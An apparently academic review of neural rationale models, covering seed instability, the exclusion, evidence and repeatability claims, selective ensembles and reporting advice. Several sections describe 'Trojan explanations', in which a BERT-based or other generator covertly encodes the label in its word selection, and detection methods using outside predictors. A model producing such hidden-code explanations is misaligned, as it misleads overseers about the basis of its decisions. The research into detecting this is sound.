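Averaging over ten seeds per group would raise the .15 and .42 from the news texts to about .64 and .88. The average might not describe how any one classifier works, but FRESH doesn't require it to.

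Weight averaging is an option that takes less computation. Madhyastha and Jain kept a running average of a network's weights and started each training pass from that average. Across their datasets, this reduced the standard deviation of performance by 72 percent on average and made the word scores more similar between seeds. Any loss in performance was usually small, but on one set of medical records the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.9 percent.

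Researchers could measure how much FRESH's rationales vary by training only the first classifier with several seeds and comparing the selected words. They could then train the final predictor several times on each set of rationales. Differences in accuracy between sets would show the effect of the selection, and differences within a set would show the effect of the predictor's seed. Joint training doesn't allow this separation, because each part's seed also affects what the other learns.

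## What one trained model's rationale can be trusted to show

Most users never compare seeds. They get one trained model and one rationale for each text, and they may conclude three things from it:

- the predictor used only these words (the exclusion claim);
- these words are the evidence for the label in this text (the evidence claim);
- another training run would select them too (the repeatability claim).

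The exclusion claim describes how one model works, so it holds for every seed, even for a run that selects only a hyphen. The repeatability claim is false if different seeds select different words. Instability affects the evidence claim less directly. If two runs select different phrases, both may be good evidence, and the disagreement shows only that neither phrase is all of the evidence. Agreement between runs doesn't prove the evidence claim, because every run may rely on the same shortcut, as RNP probably would on the first sentence of Yu and colleagues' most biased beer reviews.

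Joint training does not test whether a rationale is evidence for the prediction. Lei and colleagues wanted interpretable rationales, but they assumed that any short selection is interpretable, and their objective rewards only accurate predictions from short, connected selections.

### How far the exclusion claim reaches

Defenders of rationale models mostly rely on exclusion. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), for example, calls it the framework's unique advantage.

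The claim holds only if the unselected words are completely removed from the predictor's input. The predictor has to encode the masked text from scratch, because word vectors that the generator computed from the full text could carry information about the words left out. A word with a mask value of 0.05 still reaches the predictor, so it has to count as selected. If the model replaces unselected words with zeros, the predictor can still detect where they were.

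Even then, unselected words can influence the label indirectly, by affecting what the generator selects, so the usual claim that they make no contribution to the prediction is too strong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. Suppose that "Iran" strongly predicts a negative label in the training data. A generator could infer a negative label from "Iran" but select "disappointed", and the predictor would then output "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label, although the predictor never receives either word.

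Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. In their example, the generator has learned to imitate human rationales, which can lead it to leave out "Iran". RNP's generator does not learn from human rationales, though a penalty on length or breaks could also make it prefer one word over another. The safe claim about the excluded words is that the predictor did not use them once the generator had made its selection.

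### A generator that has already decided

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe "Trojan explanations", in which the selection encodes the label in a way a reader wouldn't expect. The generator might signal the label through the position or number of the selected words, or by selecting arbitrary symbols such as commas. It can also treat one class as the default and signal it by selecting nothing that points to the other classes, much as Gen-SPP does with its empty selections.

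To look for such signals, they trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. The classifier correctly predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 69 percent of the time on IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50 percent, and 41 percent of the time on AGNews, where guessing gives 25 percent. On Evidence Inference, it did no better than guessing.

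Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this doesn't prove the predictor uses the signal. Their results for FRESH are another reason for caution, because its masks also predicted the decisions better than guessing on all six datasets, by 2 to 10 points, even though FRESH's final predictor can't influence the selection. Evidence for different labels may tend to appear in different places. The gap between the joint model and FRESH on IMDB (69 against 54 percent) is more suspicious, but it comes from only one dataset.

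They then list claims that users might reasonably make about highlighted words, such as that the words include everything that informed the decision, and argue that a model that selects and then predicts can't guarantee any of them. This goes slightly too far. One listed claim is that the words are sufficient for making the decision, which is true by construction for the model's own predictor, though it may not be true for anyone else.

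### A generator that nobody understands

Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that a rationale explains nothing unless people also understand how the generator chose it. They construct a model to prove the point:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Let the generator select the first word if this classifier predicts "positive", and the first two words if it predicts "negative".
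3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's label from the selection.

The model is as accurate as the ordinary classifier and just as opaque, yet it satisfies the exclusion claim. If the generator instead selects the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the hidden label, a reader will probably find the rationale convincing.

An earlier remedy doesn't prevent this. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) has the generator explicitly predict the label before selecting, and uses an adversary to ensure that no useful information remains outside the rationale. Zheng and colleagues reply that the generator could select all the real evidence plus the one- or two-word signal, and the predictor could use only the signal. The extra evidence would make the problem harder to notice.

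They also compare a rationale with the vector that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. Both are summaries that a black box produces for a simpler decision, and nobody accepts the vector as an explanation. But a user can read a rationale and check what it leaves out, which isn't possible with the vector.

In word-replacement experiments on film-review sentences, the rationale often changed even though the predicted label stayed the same. Five graduate students checked 100 of the replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment and that the original rationale was still adequate for those 91. But only one word entered or left the rationale in 76 percent of the changes in one model and 95 percent in the other. Both models select about four words from a 17-word sentence, so losing one leaves an overlap of 0.75.

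In a user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. They then tried to tell the real selection from one false alternative in each of 20 new cases. They were right in 45 of 80 answers (56 percent), which is compatible with guessing but also with a true success rate of up to about 67 percent. The study suggests that the generator is hard to predict from a few examples, but it doesn't test whether people could learn to predict it from many.

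### Replies to the critics

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that a classifier first predicts the label from the full text. A selector then looks for words from which the same classifier predicts the same label, and the model verifies that the two predictions match. The selector can't pass on a hidden decision, because the classifier has already made the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. The selected words are then supporting evidence, at least for this classifier.

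This gives up exclusion, since the label may depend on any word. Zheng and colleagues also object that a classifier may behave arbitrarily on partly masked text, which Jacovi and Goldberg address by including randomly highlighted texts in its training. Zheng and colleagues prefer the opposite order, in which a generator collects evidence impartially and a predictor then weighs it. Neither order makes the rationale repeatable. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many different selections will pass verification, and the classifier itself may change with the seed.

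Other replies keep the usual order and try to block hidden signals. Liu and colleagues use an attacker to find meaningless patterns and train the predictor to ignore them. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a selection to encode no additional information, shows that existing methods don't meet them, and proposes SUWR, which provably does. Such a proof would considerably strengthen the evidence claim, but it wouldn't make the rationale unique, because two selections could both be free of hidden signals and still contain different evidence.

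Yu and colleagues suggest that A2R's soft attention makes the generator itself easier to interpret, but the attention weights show only how strongly the generator favours each sentence, not why it does.

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, found that ordinary training sometimes produces the failures that critics constructed, which counters another possible defense, that it may never do so.

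### Why good accuracy does not certify a rationale

Holvoet trained a rationale model on FEVER, with BERT as both generator and predictor. Each input is a claim followed by a Wikipedia text that supports or refutes it. Checking a claim requires reading it, and a classifier that received only the Wikipedia texts was right just 53 percent of the time on validation data. A rationale that leaves out the claim therefore can't contain the evidence for the label.

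The table shows the seven runs that selected 20 percent of the input. The last column gives the accuracy of an outside predictor, an ordinary BERT classifier trained on full texts, when it received each run's rationales:

| Seed | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Share of the claim selected | Outside predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .88 | .87 | 88% | .77 |
| 5 | .88 | .85 | 94% | .81 |
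| 9 | .87 | .88 | 70% | .87 |
| 10 | .88 | .89 | 93% | .88 |
| 11 | .86 | .87 | 94% | .82 |
| 12 | .87 | .81 | 42% | .66 |
| 15 | .86 | .77 | 4% | .49 |

Seeds 11 and 15 had the same validation accuracy, but one run selected nearly all of the claim and the other almost none. Holvoet doesn't report the overlap between runs, but for these two it can't have been much above 4/94, or 0.04, within the claims. These runs are the clearest evidence so far that ordinary seeds can lead a jointly trained model to very different rationales.

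Seed 15's generator must have predicted the label and passed it to its predictor. Short inputs alone don't explain why the outside predictor failed on seed 15's rationales, because it reached .87 and .88 on those from seeds 9 and 10. Seven of Holvoet's 14 ordinary runs selected 10 percent of the input, and six of the 14 selected less than half of the claim.

Test accuracy would have raised suspicion about seed 15, but it isn't a reliable guide. Among the runs that selected 10 percent, one reached a test accuracy of .79 while selecting 15 percent of the claim, and another reached .76 while selecting 69 percent. Liu and colleagues also reject accuracy as a measure of a rationale model. In their hotel-service results, which come from a single seed, adding the attacker lowered RNP's accuracy from 97.5 to 97.0 percent but raised its rationale F1 from 33.5 to 47.1.

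Holvoet's remedy penalises the squared difference between the outputs of the model's own predictor and the outside predictor on the same rationale. This discourages a private code that only one of them can decode. In ten runs with this penalty, the share of the claim selected ranged from 59 to 99 percent. The average accuracy gap between the two predictors fell from .21 to .08 for shorter rationales and from .11 to .03 for longer ones.

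### How selective ensembles decide when to abstain

An outside predictor helps to test the evidence claim, but only retraining can test repeatability. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, offer a method for deciding when several runs agree well enough. They train n models with different seeds and count the votes for the most common label (a) and for the runner-up (b). If the two labels were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

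p = 2 · Σ C(a + b, k) / 2^(a + b), summed over k from a to a + b

The ensemble returns the winning label if p is at most α, usually 0.05, and otherwise abstains. For any given input, the probability that it returns a label other than the one most possible runs would predict is then at most α. With two possible labels, the votes needed are:

| Number of runs | Votes needed at α = 0.05 | p |
|---|---|---|
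| 5 | impossible | .063 if unanimous |
| 6 | 6 | .031 |
| 10 | 9 | .021 |
| 15 | 12 | .035 |
| 20 | 15 | .041 |

Five runs, the usual number in rationale papers, can never pass. In the experiments of Black and colleagues, ensembles of five always abstained.

The experiments used seven datasets of tables and images. On German Credit, a credit-risk dataset of only 800 people, at least two of 24 single models disagreed on 57 percent of the test cases. On the other datasets, the figure was 4 to 10 percent. Ensembles of ten or more models never returned different labels for the same case, but ensembles of ten abstained on 29 percent of cases in German Credit and 3 to 6 percent in the other datasets.

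Abstaining lowers the share of all cases that an ensemble answers correctly. In their 2021 preprint, Black and colleagues also report results for ordinary ensembles, which always answer. With ten models on German Credit, the ordinary ensembles were right in 75 percent of all cases, and the selective ensembles in 58 percent if abstentions count as errors. The selective ensembles were right in about 81 percent of the cases they did answer.

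Black and colleagues also compared the models' explanations, using the gradient of the prediction to measure each feature's importance. On German Credit, two models had on average only 1.4 of their five most important features in common for the same person, slightly more than the 1.0 that a single model's explanations for two different people had in common. On Adult, another tabular dataset, the overlap was 4.2 for two models explaining the same person and 2.3 for one model explaining different people.

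A theorem in the paper shows how this can happen between models that predict identical labels. One can start with any bounded, reasonably smooth function, even one unrelated to the classifier, and add a large enough constant to make it positive wherever the classifier predicts one label, then subtract a large enough constant to make it negative wherever the classifier predicts the other. The sign of the result gives the classifier's labels, but its gradients are those of the original function, except close to the boundary between labels.

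Averaging the importance scores over an ensemble roughly doubled the agreement on key measures, and larger ensembles agreed more. Abstaining increased agreement further where it was frequent, as on German Credit. But the guarantee covers only labels, so averaged explanations could still differ between ensembles. Nobody appears to have tested the method on rationale models.

### Pooling words over runs

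The same idea can apply to words, by counting how many runs select each word and keeping the words that most runs select. If five runs each selected 15 percent of a 140-word review at random, on average about 3.7 words would be selected by at least three runs, but only 0.3 words by at least four. Requiring four runs to agree therefore excludes most words that are selected repeatedly by chance.

Majority voting across runs works badly when a text contains several sufficient rationales. Suppose three phrases are equally good and each run selects one at random. With five runs, one phrase wins a majority 63 percent of the time, but chance determines which one. With 20 runs, a phrase wins a majority only 11 percent of the time, and otherwise the pooled rationale is empty. Adding runs therefore correctly shows that no phrase is preferred, but a user would learn more from seeing all three phrases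 and the share of runs that selected each.

Pooling also costs the exclusion guarantee. Each predictor received its own run's rationale, and probably none received exactly the pooled words. There are several ways to restore the guarantee:

- Keep the words that at least one run selected. None of the predictors received anything else, so exclusion holds for their joint vote. But five random selections of 15 percent would together cover 56 percent of the text.
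- Train a new predictor on the pooled rationales alone, as FRESH does with its selections, and use its label. Exclusion then holds for this predictor, although the pooled words could still carry a signal that several generators share.
- Show a single run's rationale with that run's label, as the paired-model method does, and report how many other runs agree.

### Five runs on one review

Suppose that five runs predict the look rating of the 61-word beer review as positive or negative, and all five predict "positive". An outside predictor, trained on random selections of varying length, then reads each rationale (the figures are invented):

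| Run | Selected words | Outside predictor's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| A | a very pleasant ruby red-amber color | .94 |
| B | pleasant ruby red-amber color | .93 |
| C | ruby red-amber color with a relatively brilliant finish | .95 |
| D | a relatively brilliant finish | .90 |
| E | a full stop | .52 |

The unanimous vote gives p = 0.063, so a selective ensemble would abstain at the usual threshold. If five more runs added at least four votes for "positive", the ensemble would return that label.

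The average overlap over the ten pairs of runs is 0.18, against about 0.04 expected by chance. This average combines three situations. A and B overlap by 0.67 and point to the same evidence. A and D share no words, but the outside predictor predicts the label from either, so both rationales are probably sufficient. E shares no words with any other run and seems to use a code; without E, the average is 0.30.

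Only "ruby red-amber color" has three votes, and no predictor received just these three words, so the pooled rationale doesn't show what any of the five labels depended on. The 12 selected words and symbols together meet the exclusion claim for the vote, but they include E's full stop. The majority also drops "a relatively brilliant finish", which has two votes and may be just as good.

An honest report on this review would cover all five runs. All of them predicted a positive look, three relied at least partly on the colour, two relied at least partly on the finish, and one, run E, selected nothing meaningful. A user who received only run E would have had the same label but no usable explanation.

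### What a paper or audit should report

Liu and colleagues ran five seeds for graph classification but only one for text, because they considered training on graphs less stable. Yet RNP's rationale F1 varied less between seeds on their graphs (standard deviations of 3.6 and 3.8) than on beer aroma in the cross-entropy study, so text experiments need several seeds too.

A paper on a rationale model should therefore give:

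- how the model removes unselected words, and whether the predictor can still detect their positions;
- the number of runs, including failed or discarded ones, and how the researchers chose the final model;
- label accuracy, share of text selected and rationale F1 for each run, since an average can hide a collapse;
- an outside predictor's accuracy on each run's rationales, and on short selections known to contain the evidence;
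- the overlap between runs on texts where they predict the same label, next to the overlap expected by chance;
- for pooled rationales, the voting rule, the share of texts with no winning words, and which predictor produced the label.

Ten runs are a sensible minimum. With ten, the test allows one run to disagree with the rest. Ten good runs also put an upper bound of about 26 percent on the true failure rate, compared with 45 percent for five. Researchers who already train five runs can publish the masks with little extra work, so that others can calculate the overlap.

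An auditor with access to only one deployed model can inspect the code to confirm that the predictor receives only the selected words, and can use an outside predictor to look for hidden signals, but can't tell whether another training run would select the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person disputing a decision may object that the model wrongly ignored a word, even though the generator read that word and may have relied on it. If the operator retrains the model before the appeal, the same decision may come with a different rationale, so the operator should keep the original model and its seed.
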